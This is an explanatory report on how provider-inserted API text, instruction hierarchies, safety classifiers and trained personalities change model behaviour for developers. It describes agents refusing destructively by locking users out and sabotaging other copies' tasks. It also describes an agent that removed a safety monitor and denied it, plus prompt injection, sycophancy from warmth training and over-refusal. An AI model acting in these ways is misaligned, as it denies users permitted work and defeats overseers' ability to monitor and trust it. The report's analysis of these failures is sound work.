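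Bianco would reply that attackers can use other models, but some evidently still want Claude. Anthropic's *Security* page summarises a September 2026 report on operations in which attackers tried to use the company's models, and which it had disrupted over the previous eight months. The attackers may have found Claude more capable or just more convenient, but either way, blocking them made their work harder.

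The effect of these safeguards depends on how far the best restricted models are ahead of the open ones. If the gap is small, as Bianco believes, the safeguards deny attackers little, and defenders lose little by switching to an open model, as Hugging Face and the engineer did. A large gap would mean that the safeguards withhold something valuable from both groups, making verified access much more important. Anthropic's tests at the launch of Fable 5 support the second view for at least some tasks. Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 at developing attack code, while Fable, with its classifiers on, performed about as well as Opus. But this comparison covers only Anthropic's own models, so it doesn't show how close the open-weight ones had come.

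Neither view justifies blocking a one-line fix in someone's own code. Anthropic admits in the system card that it put robustness and coverage ahead of precision to launch Fable sooner. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

### When a refusal does damage

A mistaken block usually only delays the user, but an agent (a model that carries out tasks with access to files and other programs) can do more harm if it acts on its own suspicions. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, collects examples of what it calls destructive refusals. In one, an agent locked someone out of their company's AI system for more than 24 hours. In another kind of case, an agent leaves notes in its memory files to stop other copies of the model from completing the task.

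The essay accepts that refusals are necessary but argues that an agent should only stop and tell the user, leaving the provider to decide whether to ban the account or notify the authorities. hadad gives the example of routine maintenance on a hospital's medical records. If the agent mistakes the work for an attack and locks the system, doctors lose access to the records in the middle of procedures. Staff may also find it hard to talk the agent out of it, because models are trained to resist persuasive excuses.

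A third party can also exploit this behaviour by planting material that makes an innocent user look dangerous. A lockout would have less effect on the people it is meant to stop, since they can run an agent in an isolated environment with nothing important to lock. hadad also worries that a model trained to sabotage its user when it disapproves of a task may do the same in situations its developers never intended.

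The essay counts some fallbacks as destructive too. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a web page. If that text triggers a cybersecurity classifier, the task may pass to a weaker model that is easier to deceive. This risk was probably modest when Fable 5 launched, because Anthropic found that Fable 5's underlying model and Opus 4.8 resisted malicious attacks about equally well. The risk could grow if newer models improve while the fallback stays the same. For an agent with access to important systems, a developer may therefore prefer a plain block, so that a person can review what triggered it.

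## The text providers add to API requests, and the priority it takes

A provider can also change a model's answers by adding a few sentences to the request. Anthropic listed this as one way it might weaken Claude Fable 5's help with AI development, but most additions that developers have reported are more routine, such as today's date. The best-documented cases come from OpenAI's API, where the reported text grew between 2024 and 2026 from one sentence to a set of rules about formatting, length and tone.

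### A sentence about training data

In September 2024, a developer writing a test tool for OpenAI's API found that some GPT-4o models were replying to text the tool had not sent. Users in the forum thread *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI* traced the replies to the sentence "You are trained on data up to October 2023," which OpenAI was adding to the developer's system message. If that message contained only a greeting and no user had asked anything, the model responded to the added sentence as if it were a remark and confirmed that it was correct.

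The API's usage figures did not count the added sentence. In one test the developer sent 11 tokens, and the API reported 11. The sentence also affected a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini. The developer pointed out that a fine-tuned model may depend on one exact instruction to activate its learned behaviour, so an extra sentence can do more damage there than in an ordinary chat.

Another forum member, vb (2024), reported the sentence to OpenAI as a probable bug on September 8. An OpenAI representative confirmed that the company had added it deliberately for GPT-4o mini, because without it the model can't identify its knowledge cutoff and makes more mistakes about the past year's events. OpenAI could have asked developers to add the sentence themselves, but that would have relied on all of them reading the documentation. The representative called the failure to document the change "a miss"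 and said such changes are rare. The representative didn't confirm the addition for the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, where the first developer's tests gave the same result. One other user had trouble reproducing it on anything but GPT-4o mini.

A developer in the thread objected that many applications look up recent documents and include them in the request. The model then gets a document from 2024 along with a statement that it knows nothing after October 2023. That statement helps a model that has to answer from memory, but it can confuse one that has been given newer information.

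### The GPT-5 message of August 2025

The next reports described a much longer message. In *TO OPENAI*, a forum post from August 2025, a developer reproduced the text that GPT-5 apparently received before every API request. It included a knowledge cutoff of October 2024, the current date and a statement that the model was "accessed via an API". It also instructed GPT-5 to avoid heavy formatting, such as Markdown, tables and LaTeX (a notation for mathematics), unless someone explicitly requested it. The reason given was that a program might have to parse the output or an app might not display special formatting. Bullet lists were acceptable.

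This is a reasonable guess about an unknown application, since plenty of software shows Markdown as stray asterisks. The developer complained that nobody needs to guess, because the person who built the application knows what it can display.

The same post mentions two other additions. When a model searches files through OpenAI's search tool, the added text describes them as files from the user, although many developers use the tool for their own reference documents. According to the post, safety text added alongside images also causes over-refusals in applications such as image editing. The post doesn't include the wording of that text or a test of its effects, so this claim is hard to assess.

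On August 15, the programmer Simon Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through the API, with no instructions of his own, and got the right answer (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). A model can't learn today's date from its training data, so the date must have come with the request. When he added a system prompt telling the model to speak French, it gave the same date in French.

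Willison's system prompt didn't remove the inserted date, which is good evidence that a developer's instructions are added to the provider's text instead of replacing it. But his prompt didn't contradict the date, so the test doesn't show which would take priority in a conflict. Willison presumed that OpenAI's text would.

Willison also quoted a version of the message that another user, Tommy Hughes, had obtained, which included a verbosity setting of 3. On its scale, 1 means the minimum needed to satisfy the request and 10 means a thorough answer with context and perhaps several examples. The setting was a default, to be overridden by any length a user or developer requested. When Willison asked GPT-5 about its setting, the reply was about 3 out of 10. His question included the word "oververbosity" from the leaked text but not the number, so the match is some evidence that the text is accurate.

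A setting like this makes hedging harder to diagnose. If a bot leaves out the details of how to apply a weedkiller, the cause could be caution learned in training or a setting the developer never saw that favors short answers in general.

### Defaults and tone in GPT-5.2

A newer text, which a user attributed to GPT-5.2, appeared in February 2026 in a thread called *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations*. It again stated that the model was working through an API, and it still set verbosity to 3. The earlier instruction to avoid Markdown was replaced with one to use Markdown or plain text as needed for the intended audience, with no emojis unless asked. The model was also told to be concise and to give examples and longer explanations only on request.

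The new element was personality text, instructions about tone and manner. GPT-5.2 was to "Engage warmly and honestly", be direct, and avoid flattery and opening phrases such as "Great question". The user who posted the text called it damaging to applications whose developers "don't want to chat with a buddy". Warmth is no use to the garden shop's overnight review-sorting job, but several of the other rules would work well there, because short answers with no preamble or emojis also suit a program.

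The text also opened differently. OpenAI presented these rules as defaults, to follow unless user or developer instructions "explicitly override them".

### How far to trust recited text

Most of this wording comes from models that recited it, and models make things up. In the GPT-4o thread, one reply gave the model's training cutoff as January 2022 instead of October 2023. A model could also be repeating text from its training data. Willison found on GitHub that a similar prompt had already leaked from ChatGPT, and later models may well have trained on pages like that.

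Two versions of the GPT-5 text appeared at about the same time with the same opening sentences, which is some evidence that the text is genuine, although one poster may have seen the other's version. The text also resembles the system message in OpenAI's published guide to the harmony format for gpt-oss. Both include a knowledge cutoff and the current date.

The evidence for the GPT-5.2 text is weaker because it is a single post. Its overlap with the GPT-5 text could mean that OpenAI had revised an existing message, or that GPT-5.2 had learned the older message from the web and added invented details. The general meaning is believable, but an argument that depends on one word of the recited text would be unreliable.

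Tests of behaviour are more reliable, at least for facts that a model couldn't otherwise know. If a model gives the correct date, that shows it received the date, however the inserted text was worded.

### From GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2

Inserted text can also be wrong. In 2026, users of GPT-5.4 found that it gave June 2024 as its knowledge cutoff, attributed this to its system prompt, and would not reliably state later facts. According to the forum thread *`gpt-5.4` system prompt contains invalid cutoff of 2024-06*, OpenAI's documentation gives the cutoff as August 31, 2025. One user got the model to report news from as late as June 2025 without a web search. Another responder reproduced the wrong answer, thought the platform's prompt might be influencing it, and promised to raise it with the team.

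The example message in OpenAI's harmony guide also gives June 2024 as the cutoff, so an old template may have stayed in use. If a model knows about an event but declines to discuss it because of a mistaken sentence in its input, the failure is much like over-refusal, though retraining would not be the obvious remedy.

OpenAI has since acknowledged the date, though not the message. Its undated guide *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to drop the current date from their prompts because the model already has it in UTC. The guide doesn't explain how the model gets the date, but some part of the access path has to supply it. OpenAI still recommends adding a date where the application needs a local one. For example, at 9 a.m. on a Tuesday in Auckland it is still Monday in UTC, so a shop there that promises delivery "tomorrow" would need to add the local date.

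It is less clear whether OpenAI inserts a message for its newest models. *Using GPT-6.2*, another undated OpenAI guide, covers tone, caching and the placement of instructions, but doesn't give advice about the date or describe an inserted message. OpenAI may still be adding one. The omission from a migration guide is weak evidence either way, because OpenAI added the GPT-4o sentence without documenting it.

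| Model | Date of report | Reported content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | September 2024 | Training data up to October 2023 | Users' tests, confirmed for OpenAI |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Cutoff, date, API notice, light formatting, verbosity of 3 | Recited text; Willison's tests of the date and verbosity |
| GPT-5.2 | February 2026 | API notice, verbosity of 3, defaults for format, length and tone | Recited text in one post |
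| GPT-5.4 | 2026 | Cutoff of June 2024 | The model's answers, reproduced by a second person |
| GPT-5.5 | Undated | Current date in UTC | OpenAI's own guide, which doesn't name the mechanism |

Other providers may also add text. The prompts that Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps don't apply to its API, but the company could add other text there. In the February 2026 thread, two Gemini 3 models accepted a date that a developer had made up, and neither mentioned a second date. This is weak evidence that Google's API inserts no date, since the models could also have received one and ignored it.

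### The chain of command

An inserted message matters most when it disagrees with the developer. OpenAI's chain of command settles such disagreements by giving every instruction a level of authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), in the version of October 27, 2025, sets out these levels, from highest to lowest:

1. Root rules come only from the Model Spec and its detailed policies. Nobody can override them in a conversation, including OpenAI.
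2. System rules also come from OpenAI, either in the Spec or in an inserted message. Developers and users can't override them.
3. Developer instructions come from the company that built the application.
4. User instructions come from the person using it.
5. Guidelines are OpenAI's weakest defaults. Context alone can override them.

Everything else, including tool results and quoted text, has no authority by default. If a product review contains the words "ignore your instructions", the shop's model should treat them as part of the review.

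Under the Model Spec, the shop's instructions rank as developer instructions, even if a programmer sends them as a "system prompt" and assumes from the name that they have system authority.

To apply the ranking, the model collects every instruction that might be relevant. It then discards any that conflict with a higher-level instruction, that a later message at the same level has replaced, or that look like mistakes. It interprets instructions by their intent as well as their wording.

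Suppose the shop uses GPT-5 with the August 2025 message and tells the model to show prices in a table. OpenAI's text discourages tables unless someone explicitly requests one. The shop has requested one, so the two instructions don't conflict. If a customer then asks for no tables, that request conflicts with the shop's rule, which has more authority. The model might still reasonably give the customer a plain list, since the shop may only have wanted its prices to be easy to read.

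OpenAI's Responses API lets developers put instructions in a separate field or in a developer message within the conversation. Starting with GPT-6.2, the API places the field's contents after the conversation. OpenAI recommends using the field for guidance on the current request and putting standing rules in a developer message at the start. If the standing rules say to answer in English and the field asks for Spanish, the model should answer in Spanish under the rule about later messages. Older models presumably received the field first, so the same two instructions could have produced an answer in English.

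### Authority and defaults

How much OpenAI's priority matters in practice depends on how it words the message.

The verbosity setting in GPT-5's message has system authority, but it includes an instruction to follow any length the developer requests. A model that does so therefore obeys both OpenAI and the developer. The formatting rule works similarly because it has an exception for explicit requests for Markdown.

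The date and the knowledge cutoff have no such exception. Both are stated as fact at a level above the developer's, and the model has to work out what to do if the developer gives a different date or cutoff. The most innocuous lines in the message can therefore cause the hardest conflicts.

The defaults reported for GPT-5.2 also let the developer override them on tone, but only with an explicit instruction. This is stricter than OpenAI's March 2026 account of how it writes the Model Spec, in which context can shift guideline-level defaults such as tone and style. For instance, a user's request for a realistic pirate implicitly permits some swearing. In that account, only an explicit instruction can shift user-level defaults such as truthfulness, because OpenAI doesn't want truthfulness to drift without anyone having asked for it.

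If the recited GPT-5.2 text is accurate, it put tone under the stricter rule. If the shop's instructions were a page of terse, formal rules that didn't mention tone, the model could infer under the Model Spec's guidelines that the shop wants terse, formal answers. Under the inserted text, it should engage warmly until the shop explicitly tells it not to. A shop programmer who doesn't know about this default has no reason to write that instruction.

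OpenAI argues in the 2025 Spec that written defaults make a model's behaviour more predictable, and that a model can't practically work out from general principles each time what a developer wants. For example, a developer who asks for code without saying more might want a detailed explanation or only code that runs. The argument is good for defaults that developers can read, but much weaker for a hidden message, which may change a model's behaviour even when the developer's code hasn't changed.

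OpenAI promises further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour in its own consumer products, for example through system messages. It encourages API developers to follow the same principle in their products but doesn't extend the promise to the messages it adds to their requests.

### How the Model Spec changed

OpenAI published its first Model Spec in 2024. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes the order of authority in the February 2025 version as platform (OpenAI), then developer, then user. By October 2025, OpenAI had divided its own authority into root and system levels.

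Root rules apply to every copy of a model, so OpenAI reserves them for serious matters such as catastrophic risks and direct physical harm. System-level rules can vary between products or with a user's age. OpenAI can vary them by inserting a message, but that message can't relax a root rule.

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the chain of command has been updated and is now part of the section on faithfulness to human intent.

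Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the hierarchy fundamentally the same. Root instructions still come only from the Spec, and context can still override guidelines. However, the requirement to control and communicate the side effects of actions moved all the way from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it.

In the larger change, OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance and wants the model to adapt to what people prefer. It kept stronger defaults, such as approaching questions objectively. A developer can ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one based on a guess about what the user would like.

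Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted passages weren't about style. Sections telling the model to love humanity and to be curious used to have user-level priority, and he would have raised their priority instead of deleting them. His objection to the label "style" is fair, but a company that uses the model to sort reviews would probably welcome less built-in guidance on manner.

OpenAI can change the Spec and its inserted messages separately, so dropping style rules from the Spec doesn't remove them from the messages. The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in general, while an inserted message accompanies a particular request. A model with no detailed style rules in its Spec could still receive "engage warmly" with every API call, which would fit poorly with the new principle that style should follow people's preferences.

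The new Spec also covers preferences that a model infers from earlier conversations, stored memories or files. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), these may never override explicit instructions at the same or a higher level. If a customer has liked jokes in past chats but the shop has asked for a serious tone, the model should be serious. The model also shouldn't turn a one-off request into a lasting preference unless the user asks for that. These rules give developers some protection against a model's guesses about their customers, but OpenAI's instructions still have more authority than the developers' own.

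### Four models and two dates

The February 2026 thread that contains the GPT-5.2 text began with a test of priority. A developer was building an event-scheduling agent and wanted to test it repeatedly with the same search results, as though no time had passed. In a simplified version, the developer told four models to act as though it were February 6, 2026, and asked them for the date, their confidence and any sources of confusion.

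| Model | Date given | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | February 6 | No ambiguity |
| GPT-5 mini | February 12 | The system message gives February 12 and takes priority |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | February 6 | The system instruction defines the date |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | February 6 | No confusion |

GPT-5 mini responded that it was following the system message over a conflicting developer instruction. The developer had sent that instruction as a system prompt, but the model correctly classed it as a developer instruction. The answer was correct under a literal reading of the chain of command.

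GPT-5 mini was arguably wrong about the intent. The developer hadn't claimed that it was February 6, only asked the model to act as if it were. The model could have accepted that the real date was February 12 and still played along. OpenAI presumably inserts the date to inform the model, and nothing in the reported messages forbids a simulated one. The October 2026 Spec gives more weight to this kind of reading. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarises the aim as understanding what people want instead of following instructions word for word.

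The other three results don't show that the models rank the developer above the inserted date. The GPT-5.2 message that a user posted in the same thread contains no date, so if that text was complete, GPT-5.2 had no conflict to resolve. The Gemini models may not have had one either. Only GPT-5 mini's output mentioned two dates, so the test contains one demonstrated conflict, in which the model followed the provider's text.

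The developer also reported only one answer from each model. One success is compatible, at the usual 95 percent confidence level, with a model that follows the developer's date as little as 5 percent of the time. If a model follows the instruction in every one of n independent trials, the lowest rate that the results leave open is

$$p_{\min} = 0.05^{1/n}$$

With 20 successes in a row, that is about 86 percent, and it takes 59 to reach 95 percent. A developer whose product depends on a particular date can run 59 requests in a few minutes and should probably repeat them for each new version of the model, since GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 gave different answers.

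### How reliably models follow the ranking

The chain of command describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, but they depart from it in several ways. GPT-4o mini attributed OpenAI's sentence to the user, so it could not rank the sentence correctly. GPT-5 mini identified the source correctly but applied the ranking too literally. GPT-5.4 gave a false statement from a higher-ranked source priority over what it had learned in training.

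In March 2026, OpenAI released a broader measure than these individual cases, a set of tests called Model Spec Evals, with a small number of scenarios for as many of the Spec's statements as possible. OpenAI reads the results as a broad and real improvement from older models to newer ones, though it says a small part of the improvement arises because the tests hold older models to rules that came later. Because the tests cover the whole Spec with only a few examples for each statement, a good overall result would be weak evidence of how a model handles one specific conflict, such as a developer's date against the provider's.

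OpenAI also gives reasons to expect failures to continue. The company tries to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models, so training may not have caught up with the latest version. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. For example, a model that has learned to follow whichever conflicting instruction comes first would look obedient as long as OpenAI's message came first. It could fail once a developer's instructions moved to the end, as some now do with GPT-6.2.

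With the October 2026 Spec, OpenAI repeated that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. It is exploring new training methods for the five values and has promised to share results. Constantin notes that the week before the Spec came out, OpenAI disclosed a far more serious failure than a wrong date, in which one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it.

Models don't always follow developers' instructions even when no higher-priority message conflicts with them, as Gupta found with instructions to ask for clarification. If the shop's bot ignores an instruction, an inserted message may have taken priority over it, or the model may have failed to follow it. The developer can't tell which happened unless the model's reply mentions the conflict, as GPT-5 mini's did.

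## How a product's personality reaches other applications

An inserted message can set a tone, as the instruction to engage warmly did in the text attributed to GPT-5.2. A provider can also train a manner into the model's parameters, where it affects every request, even if nobody has sent any personality text. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the Model Spec, which covers default personality and style, as guidance for both ChatGPT and the API. A manner that OpenAI develops for ChatGPT users, such as the fondness for goblins in the best-documented case, can therefore turn up in the garden shop's bot.

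### From one personality to every answer

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the investigation that followed. A safety researcher had noticed a few goblins and gremlins in the model's metaphors and asked for a check on both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 percent since the launch and use of "gremlin" by 52 percent, but OpenAI didn't find this especially alarming.

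Mentions of the creatures became more common again with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and this time OpenAI found that "goblin" mentions were concentrated in responses using "Nerdy", one of the personalities ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt called for an enthusiastic mentor who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 percent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 percent of its "goblin" mentions, which is about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

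The prompt explained some of this, but the training had made it worse. OpenAI had used a reward signal to teach the model the Nerdy style. With the help of Codex, its coding agent, it compared answers to the same task that did and did not contain "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2 percent of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with creatures. (The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.)

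A third of the mentions still came from outside the Nerdy personality, so OpenAI tracked the words during training, both with and without the Nerdy prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although the reward applied only when the prompt was present. The rates could still have been very different. For example, mentions might have doubled from 10 to 20 per 1,000 answers with the prompt and from 1 to 2 per 10,000 without it.

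Refusals spread from harmful requests to harmless ones through the same kind of carry-over. Adding the Nerdy prompt to a question about compost changes only the opening lines, so training on the question with the prompt is likely to change the answer to the question without it.

The habit also spread through the training data. After the reward had made creature words more common, some of the model's answers became examples for further fine-tuning, which made the words more common still. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning examples for GPT-5.5, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. Most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

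After OpenAI retired Nerdy in mid-March, GPT-5.4 Thinking used the words less. But GPT-5.5, which never offered the Nerdy option, used them more than GPT-5.4 had without Nerdy. This is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the prompt. It doesn't show how much of the habit came from the reward, because OpenAI did not report a comparison with a model trained without that reward.

One "little goblin" in a chat does no harm, and even if the model calls slugs "garden gremlins" in the shop's product descriptions, the word is easy to search for. A tendency to agree with customers could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

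### A line in the Codex prompt

GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found out why its models kept mentioning goblins. Employees testing the model in Codex noticed the goblin references immediately, and OpenAI added an instruction to the developer prompt. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and prohibited talk of "goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless clearly relevant to the request. In Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy*, Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, observed that system prompts are usually as short as possible and assumed that the model would mention goblins a lot without the instruction.

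A prompt patch like this one is fast, because the provider edits some text and the next request includes it. It is also easy to undo, and OpenAI published a command that starts Codex without the lines about goblins. But the patch affects only the requests that contain it. A developer who called GPT-5.5 through the API with other instructions would not have had those lines, and would have had to notice the habit before writing similar ones.

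The patch also leaves the underlying tendency in place. PC Gamer mentions a user on X who reported that the goblin talk continued after the update. That is one person's report, but the instruction had to compete with the model's training and the rest of the prompt. Gizmodo's *‘Never Talk About Goblins’* shows that the published Codex prompt also includes the sentence "Tone of your final answer must match your personality". The ban is broad enough to cover pigeons, so if the garden shop used Codex to build a page for its pigeon netting, the model would have to work out that pigeons were relevant there.

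Retraining is slower but affects more applications. OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data, which should help every application that uses a later model, whatever its instructions. These changes did not help users of GPT-5.5 at launch. Filtering can also remove good examples, as it would have if OpenAI had removed every mention of frogs. Training a model to change its manner may also change which answers it gets right.

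### Training for warmth

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this risk in five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's answers in a warmer style while preserving their meaning and factual accuracy. They then fine-tuned each model on the rewritten conversations and asked it questions with verifiable answers about trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

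The original models got between 4 and 35 percent of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average, though the abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

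The researchers also tested for sycophancy, in which a model agrees with a user's mistaken belief. They added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The warm models' error rate on these questions was 11 percentage points higher than that of the original models.

A developer could easily miss the damage. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on a test of general knowledge. They also refused harmful requests at similar rates. Their answers were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average effect only slightly, to 6.99 points.

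To test whether any fine-tuning on these conversations would have done the same harm, Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral). Changes in the error rate ranged from a 3-point increase to a 13-point decrease. This suggests that warmth caused the harm, although cold and warm answers may also differ in other ways.

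### The same conversations with no change of tone

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute that conclusion in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They trained three small models on several versions of 15,870 conversations from the same collection. One version kept the original answers, without any change of tone. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on grade-school maths problems and a trivia test.

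| Model and test | Before training | Original tone | Warm tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 39% | 25% | 41% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trivia | 66% | 64% | 60% |
| Qwen3-8B, maths | 83% | 84% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, trivia | 54% | 49% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), maths | 82% | 55% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (small version), trivia | 49% | 35% | 44% |

Training with the original tone often did at least as much harm as training with the warm one. Shi and colleagues also tested three models on the earlier study's four sources of questions, and the warm version scored lower than the original-tone version in only four of the 12 comparisons. They attribute most of the damage to the training data, which consist of long conversations, while the tests are mainly single factual questions.

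The two results are less contradictory than they look. Shi and colleagues used about ten times as many conversations as the earlier study and only models with roughly 8 billion parameters, which may lose existing skills more easily. The cold-style control covered only the larger models. It's plausible that training on old ChatGPT conversations harms small models whatever the tone, and that warmth does additional harm in larger ones. Shi and colleagues also did not repeat the test in which users add false beliefs to factual questions, where the earlier study found one of its larger effects.

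The second experiment makes it harder to dismiss warmth as a cause. It used a smaller training set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests. Training on warm answers barely changed most scores, but all three models became less honest on MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Llama's score fell from 50 to 27 percent, Qwen's from 31 to 22 and DeepSeek's from 68 to 55. When the tone varied with the task, all three scored higher than with uniform warmth. The experiment had no version without a deliberate tone, so it can't separate the effect of warmth from that of the data. Even so, the results fit poorly with the abstract's statement that "Warmth is not the root cause".

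Neither study reproduces a commercial provider's training, which uses far more data and can reward accuracy and warmth together. The studies show that changing a model's manner can reduce its accuracy, but they don't show whether the default manner of a current GPT or Claude model does so.

### Warmth from a prompt

Personality text in a prompt leaves the parameters unchanged, so the fine-tuning results don't apply to it directly. Ibrahim and colleagues also gave three of their original models the warmth instructions as a system prompt. Accuracy fell less than after fine-tuning, and less consistently across models and tasks. When the questions contained false beliefs, though, it still fell by up to 14 points for Qwen-32B and up to 12 for Llama-70B.

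Shi and colleagues compared eight system prompts, from one that avoided emotional language to one that put emotional connection first. As the prompts became warmer, GPT-4o-mini's maths score fell steadily from 91.5 to 84.6 percent. Llama-3.1-8B's maths score rose from 39 to 65 percent with the warmth prompt from the earlier study, perhaps because the longer instructions also helped it structure its reasoning. The same prompt lowered its medical reasoning score from 43 to 22 percent.

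A prompt that reserved warmth for emotional content worked better for GPT-4o-mini. It kept the maths score within about a point of the baseline and produced the best trivia score of the eight. But no prompt reduced sycophancy much. With the most effective one, GPT-4o-mini still gave the sycophantic answer 89 percent of the time, and Llama 77 percent.

*Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which 13 small models played 275 characters, from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators. Each character responded to 4,950 statements of opinion that ended with a request for agreement. In nine of the models, the more agreeable characters agreed with the user more often. Yet these nine models agreed less, on average, when playing a character than when acting as a generic assistant. Llama-3.1-8B's average agreement score fell from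 0.36 to 0.05, and 99.3 percent of the characters scored below the generic assistant.

The study used keyword matching to detect agreement, so it may have missed agreement expressed in an unusual voice. A character description of 50 to 100 words is also quite different from an instruction to be warm. Still, the results suggest that the effect of personality text is hard to predict from its wording, since an agreeable character can be more sycophantic than a blunt one but less so than the model's default.

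None of these experiments tested the mix of warmth and directness reported for GPT-5.2. If the shop wants a friendly bot, its programmer can send the same hundred product questions with and without the friendly wording and count the wrong answers. Some of the questions should include a customer's mistaken belief, since accuracy fell most on such questions.

### The case for a default personality

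A model has a manner of answering even when no prompt gives it a persona. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), a study of how users judge sycophantic models, compares three prompted personas with GPT-5.4-mini without a persona prompt, and treats this fourth version as the model's default character.

Many API customers supply no personality text, but most of them probably still want replies in a usable style. For example, a small company whose instructions contain only its opening hours and delivery charges still needs polite, readable replies. As OpenAI points out, a default style saves the company from writing its own style instructions. In February 2025, OpenAI described the default as warm, empathetic and helpful.

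Warmth has benefits too. When Shi and colleagues trained Llama on the warm conversations, an AI judge's average score for its answers to mental-health questions rose from 3.47 to 4.28. Training on the conversations in their original tone lowered the score to 3.25. A company building a support service might accept lower accuracy on trivia in return for this improvement, though probably not on medical facts.

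The argument for defaults is weaker when a default has side effects that nobody chose. OpenAI wanted one personality in one product to be playful. No published rule mentioned goblins, so a developer could not have looked up the default and turned it off.

One alternative is to train a model to vary its manner with the task. Shi and colleagues tried this, with answers meant to be direct in maths, firm with users seeking agreement, professional in medicine and warm in emotional support. Llama's share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 3.7 percent to a still very low 9.6 percent, while its score on a programming test fell from 43 to 32 percent.

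A model that adapts its tone also has to recognise when emotion in a request matters. Shi and colleagues added sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks to ordinary test questions. The original Llama's accuracy on medical reasoning fell from 43 to 29 percent, and it sometimes referred the user to crisis support instead of answering. The shop's overnight job includes many such remarks, in angry reviews from customers who lost their lettuces to slugs, but the model only has to label these reviews as complaints.

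## How refusals and added text break applications

A garden shop might run an overnight job that asks a model to label each review with one word, "praise" or "complaint", and then has a program read the replies. If the model answers "Happy to help! This one looks like a complaint.", a person would understand it. But a program that compares the whole reply with the two labels would find no match, so the answer could be as useless to it as a refusal.

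### When a program reads the reply

Many applications ask for JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data. For each review, the shop's code might expect this:

```
{"label": "complaint", "needs_staff": true}
```

A strict JSON parser accepts nothing outside the braces. If the model begins with "Sure, here is the result:", the parser stops at the letter S and reports an error, even if the right data follows. A refusal produces the same error, so the programmer can't tell from the error alone whether the response contained an answer. Code that deletes everything before the first brace removes the preamble but doesn't handle refusals. A schema also prevents the preamble, but the code still has to check for refusals separately.

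Code that parses replies loosely can fail without raising an error. If a program only checks whether the reply contains "praise", it will record a refusal as praise when the model answers, "I can't label this as praise or a complaint because it describes harm to animals."

Refusals can also bias the totals. Suppose 300 of 1,000 reviews are complaints, and the model refuses 30 of those because they describe dying slugs in detail. If the program skips failed requests, it reports 270 complaints among 970 reviews, or 27.8 percent instead of 30. The error is small, but it lowers the reported complaint rate every night, so collecting more reviews won't remove it.

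### Fifty steps in a row

An agent makes many requests to finish one task, and each is another chance of a refusal. If the chance is p at every step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in n steps is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

If each step in a workflow has an independent 0.5 percent chance of being refused, the chance of at least one refusal in 50 steps is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰, or about 22 percent. Over 200 steps it is about 63 percent. Keeping the risk below 5 percent over 50 steps would require a refusal rate of about 0.1 percent per step.

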